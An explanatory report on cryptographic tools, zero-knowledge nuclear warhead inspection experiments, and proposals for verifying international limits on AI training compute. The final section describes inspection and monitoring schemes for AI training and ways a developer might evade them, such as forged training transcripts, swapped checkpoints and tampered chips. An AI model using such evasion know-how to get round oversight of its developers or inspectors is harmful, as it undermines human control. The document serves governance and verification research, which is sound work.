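# Cryptography, security and AI: how cryptographic tools could help civilisation cooperate and defend itself

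## The idea and the cryptographic tools it relies on

Cryptography is the study of how to protect information against an adversary. For most of its history, this meant letting two people who shared a key exchange messages that nobody else could read. Since the 1970s, cryptographers have also developed ways for people to show that a message came from them and that nobody has altered it, prove a fact while keeping the evidence private, and compute a joint result with a rival without either side revealing its figures. The people involved do not have to trust one another, and they do not always need a bank, court or government as an intermediary.

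Since the late 2010s a small group of writers has argued that such tools could change how civilisation holds together. Allison Duettmann heads the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that supports early-stage technology. When she opened a workshop in October 2022, she asked how cryptographic tools could help civilisation "to cooperate, defend itself, and do both in light of AI" (Duettmann and King, 2022, *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*). Cooperation here means agreements among people, firms or states that have reason to doubt each other. Defence means protection against threats such as hackers and engineered diseases, without a single protector whom everyone must obey. AI complicates both because AI systems may become parties to agreements and may also become attackers.

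### Where the idea came from

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann were concerned with catastrophic risk from weapons that a few people could build in a small laboratory, first with biotechnology and much later with machines assembled atom by atom. They thought that catching such a group would require watching laboratories about as closely as a surveillance state watches its citizens. A government could do the watching, but that tends to end in abuse. Everyone could watch everyone, including officials, which limits abuse but destroys privacy. Or an automatic network could watch and reveal nothing to any human until someone crossed a tripwire agreed in advance. They thought such a network would avoid both the abuse and the loss of privacy, but would be difficult to build.

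It had a precedent of sorts in ThinThread, a monitoring system started by William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency. ThinThread encrypted data on individuals and unlocked it only if a judge found probable cause. The programme ended just before the attacks of September 2001, and its eventual successor lacked the encryption. An agency that protects privacy by choice can stop doing so, which is a good reason to want protections that no single agency can switch off. Peterson and colleagues added that the underlying computers must be secure, a condition that recurs throughout the later work. Otherwise, whoever hacks them could use the automatic monitoring for their own ends.

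The same three people developed the argument at length in *Gaming the future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022), a book on what they call voluntary cooperation. The focus of Foresight's workshops then changed as AI developed. In 2023 the themes were cooperation among humans and its extension to AIs (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*). By May 2024 the focus had shifted to making a world with many powerful AI systems, under many owners, safe and beneficial. *2024 AGI* (Foresight Institute, 2024) still described the intersection of AI, cryptography and security as "nascent". The workshop reports consist largely of talk summaries and project proposals, so they are better evidence of what people hoped for than of what works.

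Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, reached a similar position in a different way. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated his principle that people should build things that help defenders more than attackers, without handing more power to a central authority. He thinks these two aims belong together because decentralised and democratic societies do well where defence is easy, whereas people live in constant danger where attack is easy, until a protector takes charge and stays in power. Duettmann (2024) introduced an updated version of *Gaming the Future* as an in-depth treatment of themes from the movement around Buterin's essay.

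### The argument and its weak points

Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, borrows the economists' explanation that agreements fail because they take effort and resources to make and keep. People have to find partners, bargain over terms, and make sure that everyone complies. In his example, all the villagers who share a pasture would gain from a limit on grazing, but somebody must watch the field and punish cheats. If a villager's share of that burden exceeds their share of the benefit, the deal falls through. Checking compliance can also reveal secrets. An inspector who confirms that a state has scrapped a weapon may learn how the weapon worked, and that risk alone may lead the state to refuse a treaty it would otherwise want.

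The usual remedy is an authority that checks claims and enforces promises for everybody. Courts and banks mostly do this well. But an authority with power over everyone can abuse that power, or make a mistake that affects everyone. Peterson and colleagues quote James Madison on the need for a government to control the governed and then to control itself. Buterin gives a more recent example, complaining that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Rival states also often have no authority that both would accept.

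The remaining premise is that cryptography can do part of the authority's job. A proof can establish that a number was already fixed on Monday, or that a program ran as written, but it cannot find a trading partner, settle what the terms should be, or put anyone in prison. Garfinkel therefore expects the savings to come mainly in the cost of compliance, and he doubts that they will be large. He argues that contracts written as software can fill "only a sliver" of the role of ordinary contracts, and that many existing institutions may be good enough that few people bother to replace them. He wrote most of his text in 2017 and his figures on speed are dated, but his point about institutions does not depend on them.

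AI makes the case for defence more pressing. Mark Miller told the 2022 workshop that the infrastructure on which people cooperate has extremely bad security, and that the damage had so far been limited because hacking took so much human effort. AI was already changing that. But Buterin thinks the most compelling criticism of his own position also comes from AI. If machines match human ability within about three years and far exceed it three years later, there is no time to build all these defences, and somebody must slow the dangerous work down. He replied that he favoured legal liability and, if that proved too weak, industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign a permission every week. The signatures are cryptographic, but the plan still gives three central bodies the power to shut down the world's largest computers, so even Buterin, a convinced decentraliser,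 would rather leave some jobs to institutions.

### Commitments and signatures

The simplest tool is the hash function. It turns any piece of data, from a word to a whole library, into a short code of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint of the data. Anyone with the data can quickly recompute the code, and a tiny change to the data gives a very different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find data that produces a given code, or to find two pieces of data that produce the same one.

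One can use a hash function to build a commitment, which is a published value that fixes a secret but keeps it hidden until its owner chooses to reveal it. Suppose a town sells a plot of land by sealed bids, in thousands of euros, and each bid must be a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Ana wants to bid 410. She does not trust the town clerk to keep her bid from his friends, so she publishes only the hash of "410". Ben, who has not bid yet, computes the hash of every number from 1 to 1,000, which takes a laptop well under a second. He finds the one that matches Ana's and bids 411.

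A hash is hard to reverse only when there are too many possible inputs to try, and here there are only a thousand. Ana therefore picks a random number r of 128 binary digits and publishes the hash of "410, r". This hides her bid, because r has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine testing a trillion of them each second would need about 10^19 years to try them all for a single bid. When bidding closes, she reveals 410 and r, and everyone recomputes the hash. She cannot pretend that she bid 350, because she would need another random value that gives "350" the same fingerprint, and the hash function makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers call such a commitment hiding and binding.

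Two gaps remain. Ben can copy Ana's published hash, wait for her to open it, and repeat her opening as his own, which gives him a tie. Putting the bidder's name inside the hash stops this. Also, nothing forces Ana to open her hash, so she can keep quiet if she regrets her bid.

A digital signature stops Ben from bidding in Ana's name. Ana holds a pair of keys, one private and one public. A signing procedure takes her private key and a message and produces a number, the signature. A checking procedure takes the message, the signature and her public key, and accepts only if the signature was made from that message with her private key. Anyone can therefore check that a message was signed by Ana, and nobody else can sign for her, at least while her key isn't stolen. The same kind of key pair also allows public-key encryption, in which anyone can use the public key to scramble a message so that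 only someone with the private key can read it. Garfinkel reports that Estonians have already made hundreds of millions of digital signatures with their national identity cards.

### Proofs that keep a secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Garfinkel illustrates this with cups of balls. Alice wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls, say 7 each, without telling him the number. She secretly puts 250 balls in a bucket and announces that it will hold 257 once she pours in either cup. Bob chooses a cup at random, Alice pours it in, and Bob counts the balls in the bucket.

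If the cups were unequal, say 7 and 8, her announcement could be right for only one of them, and Bob would catch her half the time. So they repeat the procedure with a fresh secret number in the bucket each time. A cheat survives n rounds with probability 1 in 2^n, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty. Bob sees only totals. A total of 257 could just as easily be 7 balls from the cup and 250 from the bucket as 12 and 245, provided that Alice draws the bucket's number from a range much wider than the cups could hold. Randomness hides the secret here as it did in the auction. Bob must also choose his cup at random, because if Alice could predict his choice, she could cheat in every round.

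The same pattern works very widely with numbers in place of balls. Anyone who can practically prove a mathematical statement can also prove it in zero knowledge. Ana could prove, for instance, that her sealed bid exceeds the reserve price. The checker does not have to be present. A standard method, due to Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, takes the random challenges from a hash of the prover's own messages, so she can publish a single proof for everyone. However, a cheat can then retry in private as often as she likes, so one chance in a million of success is too high, and designers aim for something nearer 1 in 2^128.

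Succinct proofs let someone check a computation that would take too long to repeat. Suppose a cloud company claims that program f, run on input u, gave the result y. The customer could run f again, but that would defeat the purpose of hiring the company. Instead, the company can supply a succinct proof, a short string that convinces her that y = f(u) and takes far less work to check than running f. In one family of these proofs, called STARKs, the prover records every step of the computation and encodes the record so that a single false step would corrupt a large part of it. The prover then commits to the encoded record with hashes and reveals its contents at a few positions that the prover could not choose. SNARKs, the other common family, give shorter proofs. Many SNARKs need a setup in which the participants generate secret numbers and then destroy them, since anyone who kept those numbers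 could forge proofs.

A succinct proof need not hide anything. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the academic blockchain initiative IC3, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out that the industry often labels systems "zk" (zero-knowledge) when they use only the shortness of the proofs. They also show that a proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. In one benchmark they cite, it took around a minute to prove one run of a neural network with 18 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

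### Computing on data that nobody shows

The maker of a zero-knowledge proof must know the whole secret. When several people hold separate secrets, they need secure multi-party computation, which lets them compute a joint result while each keeps their own input private.

For example, suppose hospitals A, B and C have 12, 30 and 8 cases of a disease and want to learn only the total. Each splits its figure into three random-looking pieces that add up to the figure when only the last two digits of the sum are kept. A splits 12 into 71, 85 and 56, which sum to 212. B splits 30 into 14, 93 and 23, and C splits 8 into 40, 5 and 63. A then receives everyone's first piece, B the second and C the third, so A holds 71, 14 and 40. A adds these and announces the last two digits of the sum, 25. B does the same and announces 83, and C announces 42. These three numbers sum to 150, and the last two digits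 give the total, 50. B has seen A's piece 85, but that piece on its own is consistent with any count from 0 to 99.

If B and C share their figures with each other, however, they can subtract them from the total of 50 and learn A's. No protocol can prevent this, because B and C are using only the result and their own figures. The parties have to decide beforehand whether the result is safe to reveal.

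Multiplication and comparison require more messages than addition, which makes large computations slow. Allen and colleagues report that a language model with 7 billion parameters takes about five minutes to produce each word or word fragment this way. Smaller tasks were practical as early as 2008, when more than a thousand bidders in Denmark used multi-party computation in a sugar beet auction to avoid showing their bids to one another or to an auctioneer.

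In homomorphic encryption, one party does nearly all the computation. For example, a patient encrypts her genetic data and sends it to a company. The company performs operations on the encrypted data that correspond to adding and multiplying the hidden numbers, then returns an encrypted answer that only she can read. In 2009, Craig Gentry found the first scheme that could handle any computation. It was very slow, and even in 2021 Garfinkel estimated, very roughly, that homomorphic encryption made computation a billion times less efficient.

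### Sealed chips and shared records

Hardware can achieve something similar much faster. A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that runs a program shielded from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. A process called attestation lets the user check that the right program is inside. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one she expected, and only then sends her data through an encrypted channel. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown at under 7 per cent for a language model of 8 billion parameters and near zero for a larger one, whereas the purely mathematical methods need minutes.

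A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep without a central operator. Each block of the record contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on the next block. In the older procedures, the record stays reliable as long as at least two-thirds of the computers follow the rules. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, was the first blockchain to let any computer join, and it ties influence to spending on equipment and electricity so that nobody can take over by posing as many computers. Blockchains have two drawbacks by design. Everyone can read the record, and every participating computer repeats every calculation, so users pay for each step.

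A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them according to its own rules. In the town's auction, the commitment alone let Ana refuse to open her bid without penalty. A smart contract can discourage this by taking a deposit with each sealed bid and keeping the deposit of anyone who fails to open. The contract can read only what is on the blockchain, so for outside facts, such as whether the town has handed over the land, it depends on a service called an oracle to supply them.

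### What each tool secures, and whom one still has to trust

Allen and colleagues sort the guarantees under three long-standing headings of computer security. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the data or the computation. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret. Availability means the system keeps working and nobody can shut a legitimate user out. Few tools offer all three. A blockchain offers strong integrity and availability but has no confidentiality of its own. A sealed chip offers integrity and confidentiality but not availability, because its owner can always switch it off.

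None of the tools abolishes trust either. They move it, and where they move it to differs a good deal.

| Tool | What it secures | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A secret until its opening, and its value afterwards | A hardness assumption |
| Digital signature | The origin and wording of a message | A hardness assumption, and the owner's care of the key |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The truth of a statement and the privacy of the evidence | A hardness assumption, and in some systems the setup |
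| Succinct proof | The correctness of a long computation | A hardness assumption, and in some systems the setup |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data that someone else processes | A hardness assumption |
| Multi-party computation | Each party's input | Enough parties that do not collude |
| Trusted execution environment | A program and its data | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine |
| Blockchain and smart contract | A record and the rules for changing it | An honest majority, often two-thirds |

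A hardness assumption is the unproven belief that solving some mathematical problem takes more computation than any attacker can manage. Relying on it doesn't require trusting any person or company, and thousands of specialists may have tried to refute it. It can still turn out to be false, and in 2026 AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that was in use.

The need to trust a chip maker is easier to understand, but that trust is harder to verify. Allen and colleagues note that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake device. Attackers have also extracted secrets by exploiting ordinary mistakes in chips, and the shielding is meant to stop hostile software, not someone with tools and physical access to the machine. These risks may be quite acceptable to two companies that rent computers from a reputable cloud provider,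 but probably not to two hostile states, one of which hosts the chip factory.

Relying on an honest majority means assuming that most participants have no reason to conspire. The number of honest participants required varies, and in some forms of multi-party computation one is enough to protect everyone's privacy. If a majority on a blockchain does conspire to rewrite the record, others can see that it has changed, but if the parties to a multi-party computation secretly pool their pieces, the victim may never find out.

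None of the tools in the table can guarantee that its inputs are true, which Allen and colleagues distinguish from the integrity of the computation. An oracle can guarantee that a report of rain in New York came from a particular weather site, but not that it rained. Similarly, a blockchain that stores a false entry will preserve it. A valid proof that a firm computed its tax correctly from a declared income of 40,000 is no evidence that the firm earned 40,000, and better mathematics or chips would not change that. Someone has to inspect the books or build a measuring instrument that both sides trust.

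## Inspecting a nuclear warhead without learning its design

If a treaty limits nuclear warheads, somebody has to count them and confirm that each one is real. The United States and Russia have mostly avoided this by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. New START, the last such treaty between them, expired in February 2026. At the most recent data exchange, the two countries had a combined 2,893 deployed warheads. The treaty did not count stored or retired warheads, or short-range weapons (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*).

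Suppose a new treaty required each side to dismantle a thousand warheads. Either side could cheat by handing over imitations and keeping the real ones. An inspector with an X-ray machine and a good radiation detector might well notice the fakes, but she would also see the design of the real weapons. That design could help another state or a terrorist group make a bomb, and a rival who could model the weapon precisely might cast doubt on whether it would still work as a deterrent.

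The older approach uses an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the revealing measurement but shows only a green or red light. The host worries that the device keeps a copy of the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. To settle either doubt, someone would have to examine chips with millions of parts, each too small for an X-ray image to resolve.

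The two sides must also agree on which properties an item needs to get a green light. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that checked for plutonium, a minimum mass of it, and an acceptable mix of isotopes (variants of an element whose nuclei differ in weight). In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that a host who knows the required properties also knows which fakes would pass. They prefer to compare each item with a warhead known to be real. This method is harder to fool, but it requires a much more detailed measurement and therefore a better way to keep that measurement secret.

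### Detectors filled in advance

Their best-known solution, published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), works like the cups of balls in the previous section, with neutrons in place of balls. A generator fires neutrons at the warhead, and an array of detectors behind it counts those that get through. Fewer get through where more material is in the way, so the counts together would form a picture of the inside. To keep anyone from seeing that picture, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

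Suppose a detector would count 5,000 neutrons in the agreed time with nothing in the beam, and both sides agree on 5,000 as the target total. At one position, a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through, so the host preloads that detector with 2,000. At another position, behind thicker metal, only 1,200 get through, so the host preloads 3,800. The inspector may not look at the preloads. After the measurement, both detectors read about 5,000, which the inspector already knew to expect from a genuine warhead.

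The totals are approximate because neutrons arrive at random. A count of random events typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value, which for 5,000 is 71. Suppose the host has replaced the warhead's tungsten with lead, which blocks fewer neutrons, so that 3,300 get through at the first position. The total is then 5,300, which differs from 5,000 by more than four times the typical error. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large about once in 45,000 measurements. A deviation of 100 in one detector could easily be due to chance, but the average of a hundred detectors typically differs from its expected value by only about 7, so chance could not plausibly explain the same deviation in all of them.

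Glaser and Goldston (2015), in a talk also called *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, presented simulations with the same total of 5,000. The simulated object was a British dummy that weapons laboratories use to calibrate their imaging, made of rings of tungsten and other materials. Removing 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the tungsten in the dummy, disturbed the counts.

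A cheating host could preload the detectors to suit the fake. With 1,700 on the first detector instead of 2,000, the fake also totals 5,000. The protocol therefore includes a reference warhead that the inspector believes to be real. The host brings two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector decides on the spot which set goes with which item. If the host prepared 2,000 for the real warhead and 1,700 for the fake, she will swap them half the time, and the totals will be 4,700 and 5,300. Preloading 1,850 for both fails too, because both items then miss 5,000 by 150 in every round.

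With two items, a cheating host's chance of going undetected halves with each new round, as it did with the cups. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), who later built a version of the system, calculated that if ten items were tested at once, a host who put nine fakes beside the real reference would pass one round with a probability of at most 19 per cent, even if the detectors missed a tenth of all mismatches.

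The preload must also vary at random, as it does when the host makes it with a neutron beam. If the host preloaded exactly 2,000 every time, only the 3,000 neutrons from the inspection would vary, and the totals would scatter by about 55 instead of 71. An inspector who noticed this could work back to the 3,000. When the preload does vary this way, the totals for any genuine warhead follow the same distribution, and the inspector could have produced similar numbers on a computer, without the inspection.

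This secrecy needs no hardness assumption, because no amount of computing will extract a warhead design from a list of numbers close to 5,000. The inspection relies instead on two physical assumptions, that the beam is steady and that any fake worth making would change the count at some angle and some neutron energy. The inspector can become as sure as she likes by adding rounds, and an honest host still reveals nothing. A dishonest host loses this protection, because the pattern of wrong totals carries information about what is in the container.

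### Tests with metal cubes and uranium

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* describes the experiment by Philippe and colleagues, who counted neutrons using glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can boil into a bubble that stays in place, so the tube records the count without electronics that either side could tamper with. In place of a warhead, the team used an arrangement of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under a hood, with seven tubes behind it. They added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles.

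| Item under the hood | Probability of such totals if the item were genuine |
|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the reference | 0.47 |
| Left and right swapped | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube added | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10^-16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The last fake differed least from the reference item, and the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small. The totals for the matching item scattered by about 51 bubbles instead of the ideal 35, mainly because of errors in the calibration and in the measurement of the reference item. More measurements would reduce both errors. The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it is good evidence for the principle but rather weak evidence about real weapons.

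The Princeton method uses fast neutrons, which pass through different isotopes of an element in much the same way. It was already known that the method therefore might not detect a host who kept his weapons-grade plutonium (more than 90 per cent plutonium-239) and handed over reactor-grade plutonium (about 60 per cent). Its designers have simulated a remedy that uses slower neutrons. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead based their methods on the fact that each isotope's nuclei absorb radiation strongly at certain sharply defined energies.

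*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) reports a test in which high-energy photons passed through a dummy warhead and then struck a foil containing uranium, which gave off photons of its own. The more uranium the dummy contained, the weaker the foil's signal at the energies typical of uranium. An inspector could check whether two items weakened the signal equally, but not how much uranium either contained, because only the host would know how the foil was made. The test compared other dummies with a reference dummy that represented a genuine warhead. Those with all their uranium replaced by lead differed from it by 7.9 to 10.7 standard errors, and one with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. A repeat measurement of the reference dummy differed by 1.7, below an alarm threshold of 3.

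The inspector sees a whole spectrum, so this method is not strictly zero-knowledge. Uranium produces several peaks, which might give her enough equations to solve for the unknown thicknesses. Vavrek and colleagues suggest placing extra plates of undisclosed thickness in front of the warhead, so that she could work out only an upper limit. They also estimate that inspecting thick, realistic warheads would take about 15 minutes to 5 hours per view at a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million.

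Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slow neutrons and a secret filter. They tested molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium, and each measurement took about five minutes. One fake, a box that exactly matched the genuine cylinder from the front, passed from that side but failed when they turned it by 45 and 90 degrees. But slow neutrons hardly penetrate a warhead's explosive, so the host would first have to remove the plutonium core.

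Kowitt and colleagues have since tried a version of this method on real uranium. Their circuit has about 500 parts, mostly resistors, capacitors and transistors large enough to inspect one by one, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. It counts neutrons in two agreed time windows and shows the count on a row of lights. The readings for highly enriched and depleted uranium differed by 6 standard errors. The team has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on fakes with an altered shape. Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, uses a different method that records the neutrons an item gives off by itself. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* that this method accepted matching items and rejected others. They now want to meet the requirements for use in nuclear facilities.

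### The need for one genuine warhead

All these methods show only that two objects are alike. Specialists from Sandia and Los Alamos who examined the Princeton protocol in 2014 saw no way to avoid this limitation. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) write in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that all the items a host declares could match one another and still be equivalent to an empty container. An inspector who trusts one warhead can use the proof to extend that trust to the rest, but needs some other reason to trust the first.

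The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a missile that is ready for use. Inspectors arrive at a base unannounced and pick a missile at random, and both sides then escort its warhead under seal to the test site. Inspectors may still suspect that the host put a fake on the missile for this purpose. Marleau and colleagues suggest drawing several warheads and comparing them with one another. If half the missiles at a base carried identical fakes, five random draws would all be fakes only 1 time in 32. The draws would nearly always include both kinds, and the comparison would reveal the difference. To cheat reliably, the host would have to put fakes on almost every missile and so give up much of its deterrent. This argument seems strong where a state keeps many warheads of one design on missiles, but weaker for designs that it keeps only in storage.

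### Trust in the equipment and the site

Both sides must trust the equipment as well, because small faults can leak secrets. Suppose the beam delivers 2 per cent too few neutrons. In the earlier example, the genuine warhead then adds 2,940 counts instead of 3,000, and the total of 4,940 looks like ordinary noise. But if the inspector knows about the 2 per cent and the fault recurs in a hundred measurements, the average shortfall of 60 becomes clear, and she can infer that the warhead lets through about 3,000. If the beam never came on, she would see the preload alone. Marleau and colleagues point out that inspectors will also want to watch the equipment reject a fake, to be sure it works, but any failed test exposes part of the preload.

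Glaser and Goldston propose a safeguard that works like a cryptographic commitment. After the measurement, someone photographs the detectors on film but leaves it undeveloped. The host examines the detectors in private and releases them only if they show nothing sensitive. The inspector can then compare them with the developed film to check that the host hasn't altered them.

For electronic equipment, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply several copies and let the host take apart all but two. If the inspectors had tampered with two of ten copies, the host would have a 1 in 45 chance of missing both. If they had tampered with only one, the chance of missing it would be 1 in 5.

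The host must also let foreigners into a sensitive site and allow a neutron source near a nuclear weapon. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique that may have applicability* (2016) lists the safety of this among the open questions. Even a perfect inspection covers only the warheads the host declares, so finding hidden ones still requires intelligence and searches.

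According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried, by any method, to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. With New START gone, there are no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s (Kroenig and Marine, *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, 2026). Technical work continues, including a zero-knowledge scheme from the China Institute of Atomic Energy. A panel convened by the United Nations' disarmament research institute is due to present six memos on verification on 10 December (UNIDIR, *Exploring verification pathways*, 2026). In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) recommends doing verification work before a treaty is politically possible, and gives the same advice to those who hope to verify limits on AI.

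## Checking a limit on AI training between rival states

An AI model is a long list of numbers called weights, and training sets them. A computer runs the model on a batch of data, works out how each weight should change to improve the result, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of additions and multiplications it takes, known as floating-point operations. Suppose two rival states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. Each state will keep to the limit only if it can check that the other does.

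Governments have already set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The European Union places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order used a threshold of 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. The EU relies on developers to report their own figures, as the US order did. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that there is no technical way to check such reports.

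A permitted training run and a forbidden one look much the same from outside, because they use the same chips and may differ only in their code, data and length. The inspector cannot ask to see the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. She must also be sure that no larger run happened anywhere, whereas the warhead inspector only had to learn whether two objects matched. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research institute RAND, divide the task into confirming that declared computing was what the developer says it was and confirming that there was no undeclared computing. Cryptography helps much more with declared computing.

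### Rerunning random pieces of the training

The best-known proposal is in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023; Chinchilla was a language model). Built-in software on each AI chip pauses the chip at random moments and hashes the part of the weights in its memory. If the developer could predict these moments, it could swap in weights from a permitted run just beforehand. The developer keeps the weights, and the inspector gets only the hash. Even a fragment of the weights can identify the training run, because it contains millions of numbers that depend on all the data, settings and random choices used up to that point.

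The developer also keeps a transcript containing the settings, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at regular intervals. The inspector receives hashes of these, which commit the developer to a history without revealing it. Later, the inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. The two sides load the earlier checkpoint onto a small, isolated group of machines that both trust, repeat the training steps that followed, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. The same machines can add up the operations and report only whether the total is below the ceiling.

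Suppose a fraction f of the segments between checkpoints is false, meaning that a rerun would not give the recorded result. A randomly chosen segment is sound with probability 1 − f, and k independent choices are all sound with probability (1 − f)^k. The inspector therefore finds at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 per cent of the segments are false and she reruns 300, the chance that she misses them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so she catches the developer about 95 per cent of the time. This chance does not depend on the length of the run, so a run with ten times as many segments needs no more checks if the same fraction is false. If only 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks catch the developer 26 per cent of the time, and she needs about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent.

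This makes it important that a large lie should require many false segments. A developer might train a model in secret, insert its weights into a declared run as checkpoint 501, and continue honestly from there. Only the segment from checkpoint 500 to 501 would be false. If the inspector reruns 300 of 1,000 segments, chosen at random, she has a 30 per cent chance of checking the false one.

To make forgery harder, Shavit requires the developer to generate the starting weights from a short published number, which prevents it from reporting one long run as several short ones that each begin where the last ended. The developer could also commit to its data and settings before training, so that it cannot choose them afterwards to fit the weights. But Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. Other researchers have forged transcripts that passed an earlier version of the test,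 and a state may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. Inspectors still have an advantage, because the developer must commit before it knows which tests they will use.

They also have to visit the chips to check that nobody has tampered with the logging. A large run uses many chips, so a small sample is likely to include one of them. Shavit calculates that if a developer owns 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, about 60 inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations within a month of its end. A run of 10^25 operations would require about 770 inspections a year. Watching ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations would take roughly 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

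### Network taps in place of trusted chips

Shavit's plan needs reliable logging on every chip and a group of machines that both states trust, which would be hard to achieve between great powers. Researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no parts and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya cites this result in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

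The MIRI design therefore lets each state trust only its own computers. Both states need to examine only simple optical parts, such as a splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused so that light in one also enters the other.

The developer's servers sit in a guarded enclosure, and the inspector's network taps copy the traffic on the cables that leave it. Each tap hashes this traffic and sends out only the hashes. To check that the rival's device is sending nothing else, the developer gets a copy of the tap's output from a splitter and recomputes the hashes. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light, so the developer passes the signal through a relay that turns it into electricity and back into light at times the developer chooses. The inspector gets a copy of the relay's output and checks that her hashes came through unchanged.

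The developer stores the traffic itself. When the inspector challenges a random sample of the hashes, the developer feeds the matching data into an isolated room in its own building. At least three computers there rerun the work, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The fast chips that do the heavy arithmetic can be untrusted. Each side's simple control computer gives them the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed answer, so a rigged chip could not copy it.

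This design relies on physical inspection for much of the assurance that trusted chips would otherwise provide. Guards and inspectors have to check that the cables run where they should and that nothing bypasses the taps, which is easier than proving that a processor has no back door. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues arrive at a similar design, which combines narrow-purpose devices in data centres with one data centre that both sides have verified. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

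The system only has to deter cheating, not make it impossible. Cankaya assumes that a state wants to stay in the agreement while it cheats, so it will hold back if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain. Nobody has built the system, and it suits running a finished model better than training one. A model in use sends out text over fairly slow links. During training, thousands of chips exchange huge tables of numbers, so the enclosure must surround all of them or the taps must handle much faster links. Engineers do not yet know whether passive splitters work well enough on those links.

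### Why two honest runs may differ

Chips round their results, and rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. In a large training run, many chips add numbers in whatever order the numbers become available, so the results of two repetitions of the same steps gradually diverge.

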